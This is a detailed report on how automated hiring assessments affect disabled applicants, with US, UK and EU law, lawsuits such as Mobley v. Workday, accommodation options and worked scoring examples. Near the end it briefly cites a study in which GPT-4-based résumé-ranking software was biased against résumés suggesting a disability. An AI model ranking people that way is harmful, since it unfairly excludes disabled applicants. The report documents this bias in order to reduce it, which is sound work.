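A request for an accommodation usually reveals that the applicant has a disability. Even using HireVue's extra-time button does so, though it doesn't reveal which disability.

There appears to be no good estimate of how many applicants disclose a disability before an automated assessment. The closest figure comes from AFB's Workplace Technology Study of people who are blind or have low vision. AFB's *Application, Assessment, and Interviewing* reports that 81% had told their current or most recent employer about their disability, most often in the interview or in a résumé or cover letter. The share was 85% among White participants and 75% among others. People who had lost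 their sight more recently were less likely to disclose.

This figure probably overstates disclosure at the assessment stage. It covers employers that hired the participants, some of whom may have disclosed only after getting the job. Blindness is also often harder to hide than conditions such as depression or dyslexia.

People in the study who delayed or avoided disclosing their disability feared invasive questions and discrimination. One woman felt uncomfortable asking for accommodations because she doubted that employers knew what blind people need. Others did not ask until they had the job because they hadn't needed anything earlier. So when applicants don't ask for accommodations, the process may have worked for them, or they may have been afraid to ask or not known what to ask for.

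Davies and colleagues found a similar conflict in the British survey. Many autistic and other neurodivergent participants wanted to disclose to get adjustments, but some autistic participants expected employers to use the diagnosis as an excuse to reject them. Only autistic participants described having to hide their traits to get a job. Some prepared scripts or copied the manner they thought interviewers wanted. The researchers did not count how many people disclosed.

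In a conversation, an applicant can see how the interviewer reacts before deciding what to say. A few participants in the study by Kameswaran and colleagues deliberately mentioned their disability to find out whether the employer would be supportive. One blind woman pays attention to how interviewers respond to her guide dog. In a recorded interview, the applicant has no reaction to go on and must decide whether to disclose a disability without knowing who will receive the information. Disclosure can also affect how people rate a candidate.

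HireVue's opt-out from AI scoring avoids part of this problem, because an applicant can use it without mentioning a disability. It could help someone whose speech the software transcribes badly. But the person who rates the recording still sees and hears the applicant. Some applicants may also worry that opting out will count against them, despite the company's assurance that it won't.

### Getting a decision

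It makes sense to let the employer decide on an accommodation because it knows the job, but the vendor knows how the software works. A recruiter asked to ignore an applicant's pronunciation may not know whether the product scores it or whether anyone can turn that scoring off.

The product may also lack a setting for the accommodation. HireVue says employers can adjust preparation time, answering time, the number of attempts, feedback reports and who can see the scores, but none of these settings removes a feature from one applicant's score. An employer that agreed to disregard pronunciation in the AI Interviewer's English test might therefore have to skip the test or use a human rater.

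A slow answer to an accommodation request can have the same effect as a refusal. If an employer reviews applicants as their results arrive, it may fill the job while a disabled applicant is still waiting. Shock and Silverman cite earlier AFB research showing that getting an accommodation at work can take a long time. The automatic button that vendors provide for extra time avoids this delay. Employers could offer written questions or human rating in the same way, without reviewing each request.

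### Getting the accommodation to work

An applicant can be unable to use an agreed accommodation, as may have happened when Intuit offered D.K. subtitles instead of a captioner. Assessment software can also block tools that applicants already use. In AFB's Workplace Technology Study, about a third of the participants who had to take an automated screening test said it was not fully accessible.

Shock and Silverman's survey includes several accounts of barriers that more time would not have removed. A blind candidate took an English-speaking test that warned against having other applications open, so they closed their screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. Another candidate had to turn off accessibility software to finish a test. A third, who has a physical disability, needed a caregiver's help to film their face from different angles before the interview began.

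HireVue has one safeguard that doesn't require applicants to request an accommodation. If the software finds too little content in an answer, for example because the applicant didn't speak clearly enough, HireVue flags the answer for human review instead of scoring it with AI. This could protect some applicants with severe speech disabilities, but a long transcript full of wrong words might contain enough text to be scored anyway.

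Employers may not hear about these failures. In the British survey, only 13% of autistic participants had been able to give an employer feedback on its hiring process, compared with 27% of neurotypical participants. An employer that counts only requests and complaints could believe that its accommodations work well when many applicants have given up.

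## What the law requires beyond extra time

An employer may have to change the assessment itself when a disability lowers an applicant's result for reasons unrelated to the job. The main rules are in the ADA and Britain's Equality Act, which are older than most automated hiring assessments. Newer laws on AI in hiring mostly require employers to tell applicants about the software and rarely give them a right to a different test.

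### Three duties under the ADA

The ADA's employment rules cover employers with 15 or more employees. They protect "qualified" applicants, meaning people who meet the job's requirements and can perform its essential functions with or without an accommodation. The main section, published on govinfo as *§ 12112. Discrimination*, contains three separate duties that affect hiring tests.

Paragraph (b)(5) requires an employer to make reasonable accommodations for an applicant's known limitations unless it can show that doing so would cause undue hardship. The regulations, also on govinfo, define undue hardship as significant difficulty or expense, taking into account the employer's size and resources. They list changes to examinations among the possible accommodations.

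Paragraph (b)(6) prohibits an employer from using a test or other selection criterion that screens out a disabled person, or tends to, unless the employer can show that the criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The rule protects "an individual" as well as "a class of individuals", so an applicant doesn't have to belong to a group that does badly on average.

Paragraph (b)(7) requires employers to test accurately when an applicant's disability impairs their sensory, manual or speaking skills. The employer must choose and run its tests in the most effective way to ensure that the results reflect what the test is supposed to measure, not the impairment. The exception is a test meant to measure the impaired skill. For example, an employer can test the speech of someone applying to be a radio announcer.

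The EEOC's interpretive guidance on this last duty, reproduced in Corada's *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, calls for test formats that don't require the impaired skill. This goes beyond extra time, because a person with a severe speech disability who gets twice as long still has to take the test by speaking.

However, the duty to test accurately doesn't cover every disabled applicant. Facial movement is not a sensory, manual or speaking skill, so an applicant whose facial palsy leaves their speech unaffected would probably have to rely on the other two duties. Most applicants with depression would probably have to rely on them too.

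### When extra time is not enough

Extra time can satisfy the duty to accommodate. An EEOC manual reproduced by Corada gives the example of allowing more time for someone with a visual or learning disability, unless the test measures speed that the job requires. But it also says an applicant with dyslexia should get an oral test instead of a written one, unless reading is an essential function of the job. The right accommodation therefore depends on what causes the difficulty.

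Under the regulations, the employer may need to discuss the problem with the applicant, identify the "precise limitations" and look for accommodations that could overcome them. If two accommodations would both work, the employer can generally choose either one, even if the applicant prefers the other. But an accommodation that has no effect on the limitation doesn't meet the employer's duty.

Applying the three duties to applicants from earlier sections gives different results:

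| Applicant | Assessment | Effect of extra time | Duties that may remain unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reader with dyslexia | Timed questions, with scores based on content | Removes the disadvantage | Usually none |
| Person with severe dysarthria | Recorded answers, with scores based on a transcript | Lets the applicant finish | All three, because the software still mishears the answer |
| Person with facial palsy | Recorded answers, with scores partly based on facial movement | None | Accommodation and screening out |
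| Person with depression | Untimed personality questionnaire | None | Accommodation and screening out |

The table assumes that each person could do the job and would otherwise have advanced. It applies the wording of the statute and does not describe court rulings.

If the applicant with dysarthria asked only for more time to speak, the employer could argue that it met the duty to accommodate by granting the request, and it may not have known that the software would mistranscribe the answers. But paragraph (b)(6) does not mention known limitations or requests. If the transcript errors cost a qualified applicant the job, the employer may still have screened them out unlawfully. Under paragraph (b)(7), the question would be whether the score reflected the applicant's answers or their speech.

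In the worked example about time pressure and presentation, extra time raised the disabled group's pass rate from 1.0% to 3.1%, while 10% of equally able applicants passed. An employer with records showing that it granted every request for extra time in that group could still face a strong claim that its scoring screened out disabled applicants.

Applicants should still ask for what they need, because the EEOC manual says an employer has to provide a test accommodation only if the applicant requests one. Under the EEOC's 2022 guidance, an applicant can make a request just by telling the employer that a medical condition may make the test difficult or lead to a less acceptable result. They don't have to mention the ADA or use the word "accommodation". Telling the vendor can be enough. If the vendor ignores the request, the employer is likely responsible even if nobody told it.

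The guidance also advises applicants who discover the problem after a poor result to contact the employer or vendor, explain how their disability affected the result and ask to be reassessed in another format. It encourages employers to train staff to handle such requests.

### The business-necessity defence

An applicant who brings a screen-out claim must show that the test or criterion screened them out, or tends to screen out people with their disability. Under section 12113, the employer must then show that the criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that the applicant could not have met it with a reasonable accommodation.

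This last requirement often decides whether the employer has to change the test. The EEOC gives an example of how a validated test can still exclude someone unlawfully. An employer uses a video game to measure memory for a job that requires a good memory. The employer may have good reason to require a score of 90%, but a blind applicant who can't see the game will fail however good their memory is. A spoken memory test might measure the same ability.

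Validation can support an employer's defence, but the EEOC notes that the federal guidelines on validating selection tests, including the four-fifths rule, do not apply to disability discrimination. An employer therefore can't defeat a disability claim just by showing that its software meets those guidelines.

The defence must also account for accommodations on the job. In another EEOC example, an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder scores low on the ability to ignore distractions. The score may correctly predict that they would struggle in a noisy office. But if they could do the work with noise-cancelling headphones or a quiet desk, rejecting them because of the score may be unlawful. A model trained on employees working under normal conditions has no data on how this applicant would perform with headphones.

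An employer doesn't have to lower its production standards or remove an essential part of the job. It can still test for speed or expressiveness if the job requires them. However, a requirement to smile at guests would be harder to defend than a requirement to make them feel welcome.

The EEOC recommends measuring the abilities a job requires directly, instead of inferring them from characteristics that correlate with them. For a job that involves writing reports, for example, it suggests avoiding software that compares an applicant's personality with that of successful report writers. The recommendation does not ban indirect measures, but an employer that asks for a writing sample would find it easier to explain why the result matters.

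No published US ruling appears to address whether an AI-scored interview meets the business-necessity defence when the applicant is disabled. The statute puts the burden of proof on the employer, but it is uncertain how much evidence a court would require from an employer or vendor.

The ADA also generally bars employers from using an assessment to ask about disability or conduct a medical examination before a job offer, though they may request documentation to support an accommodation. The EEOC did not consider a question about being "generally optimistic" to be disability-related. But if someone with major depression answers it honestly and loses the job as a result, the test may still screen them out unlawfully. The ACLU's complaint about Aon raises a similar issue.

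### The status of the federal guidance

The EEOC published its guidance on software and the ADA on 12 May 2022. The guidance had no legal force of its own and was meant to explain how existing law applied to hiring software. Its examples of accommodations included extended time and alternative versions of a test.

The EEOC no longer publishes the document. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (February 2025), an article by the US law firm Cooley, reported that the agency had removed it and the accompanying tips for workers after Andrea Lucas became acting chair. According to the National Law Review, a short page called "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA" remained online, but its links to both documents no longer worked. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, confirms the removal.

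Removing the guidance did not change the three duties, which come from the statute and regulations. Employers can still read archived copies of the guidance, and courts can consider its reasoning, but an applicant can't present it as the agency's current advice. The EEOC's capacity to investigate has also shrunk. Seyfarth reports that the agency eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists, whose work is critical in cases about unintentional discrimination.

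The US Department of Justice's page on hiring algorithms, still online in July 2026, says that if a test eliminates someone because of their disability even though they can do the job, the employer must use an accessible test of job skills or adjust the process in some other way. It also recommends that employers tell applicants what technology will evaluate them and how, so that they can decide whether to ask for an accommodation.

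That page is also non-binding, and the department can withdraw it at any time. The department enforces these rules only against state and local government employers, while the EEOC handles private ones. The page still refers readers to the EEOC's 2022 document for more detail.

### The Brookes case

The clearest ruling on changing a computer-marked hiring test is the British Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *The Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017). Terri Brookes, a law graduate with Asperger's syndrome, applied to train as a government solicitor. Several thousand people applied each year for about 35 places.

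All applicants first had to pass an online situational judgement test. A computer marked their multiple-choice answers against a fixed key. On 26 June 2015, before applications opened, Brookes asked for adjustments because of her Asperger's. She wanted to answer the questions in a few written sentences instead of choosing from a list.

Four days later, the recruitment team told her that no alternative format was available. It said that "time allowances" were available, along with a guaranteed interview for applicants who passed this test and two later ones. Brookes complained that the testing discriminated against her, but submitted the test on 30 July. She scored 12 out of 22. The pass mark, which the employer set after the testing had finished, was 14.

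Law firms describe the offer of extra time differently. Faegre Drinker's *Beware of Discrimination Pitfalls in Recruitment* (2017) says that the employer gave her extra time instead of the written format. Hill Dickinson's *Disability discrimination* says that extra time might have been possible at a later stage. The judgment states that the situational judgement test, which she failed, had no time limit, so extra time could not have helped her there. It does not say which stage the time allowances were for, though a later stage is the most likely explanation.

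Brookes represented herself at an employment tribunal and won in 2016. The tribunal found three kinds of discrimination under the Equality Act: indirect discrimination, failure to make a reasonable adjustment, and unfavourable treatment because of something arising from her disability. It awarded her £860 and recommended that the employer apologise and make its testing more flexible.

The employer appealed on two main grounds. The first was that the evidence didn't show the format had disadvantaged Brookes personally. Some autistic people do well on multiple-choice tests, and the tribunal itself had called the medical evidence inconclusive. No other applicant who had declared autism or Asperger's had asked for a different format.

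The appeal tribunal found the original reasoning sound. Brookes had difficulty imagining hypothetical situations, which both psychiatric experts linked to a disadvantage in this kind of test. Her university had adjusted her exams, and a later course provider accepted that written answers should replace multiple-choice questions where appropriate. Few applicants had declared autism or Asperger's, and only one of them had passed. The employer had offered no other explanation for her score. The original tribunal found that she failed because of her Asperger's, but the appeal tribunal said she only needed to show that the format made passing substantially harder.

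The employer also argued that the test's purpose was to find lawyers who could make effective decisions, and that being able to handle the multiple-choice format was inseparable from that ability. It said written answers would require human judgement, make applicants harder to compare and cost more.

Both tribunals accepted that the employer had a legitimate reason to test decision-making, but rejected the claim that only multiple-choice questions could do so. Brookes asked only that the employer let a small number of applicants answer in another way if they requested it. The original tribunal accepted that running two formats would be less convenient and might introduce some subjectivity, but found that the disadvantage to Brookes outweighed this. It also found that the employer had refused "on principle rather than on practical grounds".

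The case has limits as a precedent. The appeal tribunal decided only whether the original tribunal had made a legal error, and another tribunal could reach a different conclusion on different evidence. The test also used a fixed answer key, not a model trained on past applicants. But an employer using a trained model would face similar questions about whether the format puts the applicant at a disadvantage, what ability the test is meant to measure, and whether the employer could reasonably measure that ability another way.

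### European and state rules on AI in hiring

The EU's AI Act deals most directly with software that interprets faces and voices. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment. The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as facial movements or the sound of a voice, but not emotions inferred from a transcript alone.

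The ban may also allow some facial scoring. The Act's preamble excludes software that only detects an obvious expression, such as a smile, without using it to infer an emotion. A vendor could argue that a model giving points for smiling falls outside the ban, although that argument would be harder to make if the vendor described the result as enthusiasm. An applicant with facial palsy would lose the same points under either description.

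The AI Act separately classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its rules for such systems include requirements for human oversight and accessibility, and a duty to tell people that the system is being used on them. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU lawmakers appear to have agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The rules don't give disabled applicants a general right to a different test. For that, applicants would have to rely on national laws that implement the EU's 2000 employment equality directive, which requires reasonable accommodation.

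California's Civil Rights Council addressed disability more specifically in rules that took effect on 1 October 2025. Under these rules, software that measures reaction time or dexterity, or analyses facial expressions or tone of voice, may discriminate against disabled applicants. To avoid this, an employer may need to provide an accommodation, which isn't limited to extra time. A game or puzzle that is likely to reveal a disability may also count as a medical inquiry.

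Illinois has two relevant laws. Since 2020, employers that use AI to analyse recorded video interviews have had to notify applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. The notice and explanation could help someone with a facial difference decide whether to ask for another format, but the law does not require the employer to offer one. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has also prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating on protected grounds, including disability. It also requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions.

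Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required employers to notify applicants, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026 and then appears to have replaced it with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Because start dates keep changing, employers should check the official text of both the Colorado and EU rules. Existing disability law applies in the meantime, and D.K. relied on it in her complaint against Intuit and HireVue.

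New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to tell candidates how to request an alternative process or an accommodation, but does not itself require employers to provide an alternative.

### The disability claims in Mobley v. Workday

The best-known US lawsuit over automated hiring is about screening out applicants rather than accommodating them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a large human resources company, and got none. Some applications required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. He alleges that people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on these tests and that Workday's software used the results to recommend whom to reject.

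In July 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley's disability claim in *Mobley v. Workday* to continue. The court treated it as a disparate impact claim, which alleges that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it. At that stage, Mobley only had to allege facts that made a disparity and its cause plausible. The court pointed to his rejections by many employers and to rejection emails that arrived at night, one less than an hour after he had applied.

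Workday argued that the ADA did not apply to it because it only supplied software. The court held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. The maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants would not be an agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing them. By that reasoning, a vendor whose software rejects or recommends applicants has more legal risk than one that only stores interview recordings.

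Jill Hughes, who joined the case later, brought a second disability claim. She says that Workday's software discriminated against her because of her asthma and history of cancer. HR Dive reported that the court dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim in March 2026 but allowed time to amend the complaint. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the complaint had not alleged how the software could detect Hughes's conditions.

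The amended complaint alleged that hiring software can use proxies for illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. The court let this claim proceed on 22 June 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday had argued that the new allegations went beyond the changes the court had permitted. The judge disagreed, but made no finding that the software used such proxies.

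Workday denies all the claims. It told HR Dive that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that its customers control their own hiring.

The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, including one for disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on 10 November. The company argued that employers enable different features and configure them differently, so the court would have to examine decisions job by job. It also said that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

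That comparison would help Workday if it holds up, but Bot Mutiny notes that the filings do not establish whether the software scored any particular applicant. Workday's brief discusses three features, which match résumés or applications to jobs and find past applicants for recruiters. None is described as a personality test, although such tests were central to Mobley's own disability allegations in 2024.

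Evidence about disability may also be harder to get than evidence about age or race. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data didn't include it, and employers usually have even less information about who is disabled. A person who challenges their own test result doesn't need group statistics, but they still have to find out what the software measured and how it affected the decision. The court has scheduled a hearing on the proposed classes for 9 March 2027.

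## Accommodations that change what is scored

An accommodation can correct an unfair score only if it removes the cause. An applicant whose speech the software transcribes incorrectly needs a different change from one who loses points for a still face.

| Change | Errors it removes | Errors it can leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out face and voice features | Points lost for a still face, averted gaze or flat voice | Misheard words; raters' preferences in the labels | Refitting and retesting the model |
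| Score a corrected transcript | Misheard, missing and invented words | Confusing questions; credit for long or fluent answers | Someone's time to correct the text |
| Accept written answers | Effects of face, voice and speech recognition | Difficulty with reading, writing or typing | A separate way of scoring |
| Set a work sample | Use of personality or game play as a proxy for skill | Barriers in the task itself | Designing and marking the task |
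| Hold a live interview | Misunderstandings that the applicant can clear up by asking | The interviewer's reaction to presentation | Staff time |
| Exempt the applicant from the automated stage | Every error at that stage | Errors at later stages | More people at the next stage |

### Leaving out the face and voice

Employers probably lose little accuracy by leaving presentation out of the score. When HireVue dropped visual analysis, its chief data scientist said that non-verbal data contributed about 0.25% to a model's predictive power in most cases and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). Both figures come from HireVue and cover only its own models.

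University researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) found that a reduced set of features from words, voice and face gave the best balance of accuracy, bias and fairness, but words alone did almost as well. *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 646 US adults in mock interviews for a management traineeship and compared many ways of predicting how raters judged their personality. The best methods combined words, voice and face, but only modestly outperformed those that used words alone.

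Wang and colleagues found a larger loss when they removed the audio or video. But they measured agreement with human ratings of recorded interviews. If the raters reacted to candidates' faces and voices, a model's scores will match those ratings less closely without the audio or video, and some of the lost agreement may have come from the raters' bias.

A vendor that removes face and voice features should also refit the model, because it chose the other weights with those features included. Even then, scores based on an applicant's words can reflect some of the preferences of the people who rated the training answers. HireVue said in 2022 that it had trained its system on more than 125,000 ratings of 30,000 earlier answers.

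Some researchers are still developing hiring software that analyses faces. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) describes software that judges applicants' honesty from their facial expressions and head movements. The researchers built it from 121 recordings of people applying to a Taiwanese company. Facial palsy or a tic changes the movements that such software measures.

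### Changing the answer format

Correcting a transcript is a small change, because the applicant answers the same questions and the same model scores the answers. If correction takes four times as long as listening, correcting an applicant's five answers of one minute and 45 seconds each takes about 35 minutes. The corrector has to understand the applicant's speech, so a stranger may do little better than the software. Applicants could correct their own transcripts, and the employer could check a few sentences against the recording to make sure they hadn't improved their answers.

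No published experiment appears to compare interview scores before and after the transcript is corrected. A corrected transcript would also be more accurate than everyone else's, but the advantage is small. An ordinary applicant in the earlier example lost only 0.025 points to misheard words.

Written answers avoid speech recognition, but a model fitted to transcripts of speech may misjudge them. People often write less than they would say, so a model that gives credit for word count would score them lower. The vendor would have to test its model on written answers, or the employer could have people rate them. Writing would also put some applicants with dyslexia at a disadvantage, so it should be optional.

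A work sample suits applicants whose disability affects what the assessment measures, such as someone with depression who scores low on Positivity. For a customer service job, the employer could ask the applicant to reply to three complaints. The US Department of Justice gives the example of an applicant with a vision impairment who could work as a staff assistant in a school district but does badly on a computer test that requires sight. A short task that works with the applicant's own screen reader would be more like the job. No published study seems to compare disabled applicants' results on work samples and automated assessments, so the case for work samples rests mainly on their similarity to the job.

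A live interviewer can rephrase a question or notice that the applicant has misunderstood it. One participant in the study by Luria and colleagues normally matches the interviewer's level of engagement and found it hard to talk without knowing how the answers were coming across. But other participants liked having time to prepare and record answers at home. An employer that switched every disabled applicant to a live interview would make things worse for some.

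### An applicant with facial paralysis

Suppose an applicant with facial paralysis applies for a job as a data analyst. The employer uses a recorded interview and the scoring formula from the earlier example:

score = 0.7 × content + 0.3 × presentation

The employer should first identify the construct, which is the ability the assessment is meant to measure. Suppose the job involves finding errors in data, choosing a suitable method and explaining the results to managers. In one interview question, applicants give an example of explaining a difficult result, so that the employer can measure how clearly they explain things. A manager can understand a clear explanation from someone whose face hardly moves, or from an email, so facial movement is not part of this construct.

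The applicant loses 1.5 standard deviations on presentation, as in the earlier example. About 3.1% of such applicants would pass a cut-off that 10% of equally able applicants pass, and extra time would not change that figure.

The simplest correction is to replace the applicant's presentation score with the average, which is 0. The total is then 0.7 × content, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The cut-off is still 0.976, so it is now

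0.976 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.39

standard deviations above the mean, and 8.2% pass. There is still a shortfall because other applicants can make up for a slightly weaker answer with a good presentation score, and this applicant can't.

A better method is to compare the applicant's content score with everyone else's content scores. If the employer sets the cut-off at the content score that 10% of typical applicants reach, 10% of equally able applicants with facial paralysis will reach it too.

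The employer should also check the transcript. Facial paralysis can make it hard to close the lips for sounds such as "p" and "b", so the software may transcribe some words incorrectly. The next table shows the effect if these errors lower the content score by 0.5.

| Scoring | Pass rate if the transcript is accurate | Pass rate if misheard words cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 3.1% | 1.0% |
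| Average presentation score | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| Content compared with content | 10% | 3.7% |
| Content compared with content, corrected transcript | 10% | 10% |

For this applicant, the smallest change that measures the construct fairly is to score only the content of the answers, using a transcript that someone has checked. The questions, time limits and standard stay the same. If a recruiter then chooses between the top applicants by watching their videos, the applicant's face can still affect the result. The recruiter should read the transcripts instead, at least at this stage.

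If the vendor cannot separate content from presentation, a person could score the transcript with the same guide, or the employer could ask the applicant to find the errors in a small spreadsheet and write a paragraph about them. The spreadsheet task would measure more of the job, but it would take longer to design, and its results would be harder to compare with other applicants' interviews.

One participant in the study by Luria and colleagues had a severe facial disfigurement from a gunshot and couldn't really smile or frown. The software classified only one participant as "happy" at any point, giving that person the label for two of nine answers and "disgust" for the other seven. An employer would learn nothing about an applicant's skill at data analysis from either label.

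### Human review

The most common proposal is to have a person review the results. Participants also suggested this safeguard most often to Luria and colleagues. One said that employers "should actually watch the interview".

A reviewer has to play the recording to notice a garbled transcript or a misheard question, and may trust the software's score too much if they see it first. Luria and colleagues cite research in which people tended to believe software's output and correct too few of its errors. The reviewer should therefore rate the answer before seeing the score.

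If recruiters watch only the interviews that the software ranks in the top 10%, they will miss any good applicant it ranked lower. Reviewing every interview would remove most of the savings from automation. A cheaper option is to review the interviews of anyone who asks, along with answers that were hard for the software to transcribe.

Replacing the software with a person doesn't remove the effect of presentation. In the experiments on video and transcript ratings described earlier, human raters responded less favourably to autistic candidates on video. Norris and colleagues suggest using transcripts or more structured interviews so that recruiters focus on the answers.

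Human raters can also disagree a lot. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, five professional recruiters rated the mock interviews, with at least two rating each candidate. Their agreement on overall interview performance was .38, where 1 is perfect agreement, and .58 after the researchers allowed for some recruiters being stricter than others. The recruiters also rated four competencies, including integrity and collegiality, but all five ratings mostly reflected a single general impression. If a candidate's manner affects that impression, it can lower every rating.

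A recruiter's strictness matters when only a few applicants get human review. If one recruiter's ratings average 3.0 and another's average 3.5, a rating of 3.3 is above average from the first but below average from the second. Each recruiter should therefore also rate a sample of other applicants, so that the employer can adjust for strictness.

Training and a detailed scoring guide may help. Zhang and colleagues gave 12 raters nine hours of training, then had them judge personality from answers to questions designed to reveal particular traits. Their agreement ranged from .65 to .82. But they rated different qualities from the recruiters, so the training may not fully explain the difference in agreement.

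### Telling raters about a disability

Raters may judge a candidate more favourably if they know why the candidate avoids eye contact or speaks in a flat voice. Norris, Prosser and colleagues tested this in *Disclosing an autism diagnosis improves ratings of candidate performance in employment interviews* (2023), using videos of 14 autistic adults in mock interviews. The 119 raters all had some interviewing experience, and each watched one video. 38 raters received no information about autism, 40 learned that the candidate was autistic, and 41 learned this and also read a short description of how autism can affect communication.

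They rated nine qualities on a five-point scale. The table shows five of them, and its last column corrects for a likely problem with the numbers.

| Quality | No label | Label | Label and description | Rise from the label, less 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1.54 | 2.98 | 3.14 | 0.44 |
| Good communicator | 1.40 | 3.00 | 2.82 | 0.60 |
| Likeable | 1.82 | 3.33 | 3.29 | 0.51 |
| Competent | 1.85 | 3.12 | 3.20 | 0.27 |
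| Easy to work with | 1.68 | 2.86 | 2.79 | 0.18 |

The label significantly raised all nine ratings, and the description did not raise them further. The reported effects are very large, with partial eta squared (the share of the variation linked to the label after removing stable differences between candidates) ranging from .77 to .92.

However, the published results don't fit on a single five-point scale. Without the label, some candidates averaged 0, and with it, some averaged more than 4. The data without the label came from an earlier study, so the researchers probably numbered the answers from 0 to 4 in that study and from 1 to 5 in the new one. If so, the numbering accounts for one point of every increase.

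With that point removed, the label still raises all nine ratings, by 0.4 points on average, and six of the nine increases remain statistically significant. Partial eta squared falls to between about .1 and .5. The corrected rating for communication is 2.00, still below the 2.36 that non-autistic candidates received on video in the 2024 study. So disclosure probably helped, but by much less than the published figures. The researchers also didn't randomly assign raters to the condition without a label, because those data already existed.

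*Exploring Barriers to Employment for Individuals on the Autism Spectrum*, a conference abstract by Flower, Hedley and Dickens (2019), reports an experiment with much shorter videos. Each of 353 people watched ten-second clips of one autistic and one non-autistic candidate and decided whom to hire. The researchers randomly assigned them to no, brief or detailed disclosure. Across all three conditions, participants chose autistic candidates 37.5% of the time and non-autistic candidates 66.3%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people may have chosen both.

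Candidates can say little in ten seconds, so the gap probably reflects how they looked and sounded. Disclosure raised autistic candidates' employability ratings and hardly changed the others', but it narrowed the gap only slightly. Partial eta squared, calculated from the reported test statistics, was about .13 for the difference between the groups and .02 for the effect of disclosure on that difference.

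### Whether training lasts

May and colleagues tested whether training and disclosure still help weeks later. Their 285 raters watched two 14-minute videos about autism, featuring autistic adults, and had to score at least 80% on a quiz after each. The raters then scored mock interviews, 95 adults from the general population two to four weeks after the training and 190 students nine to eleven weeks after it. Each rater watched ten candidates, half of them autistic, and knew before each video whether the candidate was autistic.

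Raters in both groups were about as willing to hire autistic candidates as non-autistic ones. At the longer delay, any difference was smaller than about 0.07 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The raters still found autistic candidates more awkward (by about 0.62 standard deviations) and less likeable (by about 0.30), but also slightly better qualified. They seem to have given less weight to awkwardness in deciding whom to hire.

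The experiment had no untrained group. Untrained raters in the earlier study by Whelpley and May were less willing to hire autistic candidates in the same videos, so a real effect is likely. But the comparison can't separate the improvement due to the training from that due to the label. The two groups of raters also differed in age and education, so the small differences between the delays may not be due to time.

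*Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* notes that favourable judgements after disclosure could also reflect raters' wish to appear unprejudiced. Unlike recruiters, participants rating a mock interview don't have to deal with the consequences of saying they would hire someone.

Disclosing a disability is risky for applicants. May and colleagues cite a survey of 254 autistic adults in which those who had told their employer they were autistic were more than three times as likely to have a job. This doesn't show that disclosure got them hired, since people with jobs have more opportunity to tell an employer. In another survey of 238 autistic adults, only a third of those who had told their supervisor said the effect was positive. An employer could spare applicants the decision about whether to disclose by training all its raters and giving them transcripts.

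Disclosing a disability does not change the scores from the models described earlier, because they have no input for a diagnosis. Adding one could hurt disabled applicants, because a model trained on biased ratings might learn to give them lower scores.

A large language model can follow an instruction such as "ignore repeated words", but the employer should describe the change in scoring without mentioning the disability. Luria and colleagues cite a study in which résumé-ranking software based on GPT-4, now an old model, was biased against résumés that listed activities or awards suggesting a disability.

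### Objections to different formats

Scores from different formats may not be directly comparable, but employers can link them by having volunteers complete both formats in random order. Suppose the volunteers' recorded answers average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their written answers average 3.9 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A disabled applicant who scores 4.3 for written answers is one standard deviation above the volunteers' average, which corresponds to 4.1 on the recorded interview. With 100 volunteers, both averages would be accurate to within about 0.1 points.

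Few employers will do this for a single applicant, but a vendor could do it once for all its customers. Small employers can use a standard that doesn't require ranking applicants, for example by deciding beforehand what an answer must show for the applicant to advance. Giving everyone the same format doesn't guarantee comparable scores, because a score of 3 may reflect one applicant's mediocre answer and another's good answer that was badly transcribed.

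An alternative could also predict job performance less well, which is a serious objection if the employer replaces a tested assessment with an informal chat. But the evidence for the original assessment, such as the average correlation of .24 with job performance in the study by Liff and colleagues, may not apply to the applicant who needs the alternative. If half of that applicant's transcript is wrong, their score may be less informative than the average correlation suggests. Written answers scored with the same guide, or a task taken from the job, may well be more accurate for that person.

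Some applicants without a disability might ask for an alternative because they expect it to be easier. The employer could demand medical proof, but this would also deter people who need the alternative and have no recent diagnosis. Letting everyone choose the format removes the reason to falsely claim a disability. Applicants can still easily get written answers from a language model, and they can also read such answers off the screen while recording a video, though less easily. A five-minute conversation about the answer, by text if necessary, would be a useful check in both cases.

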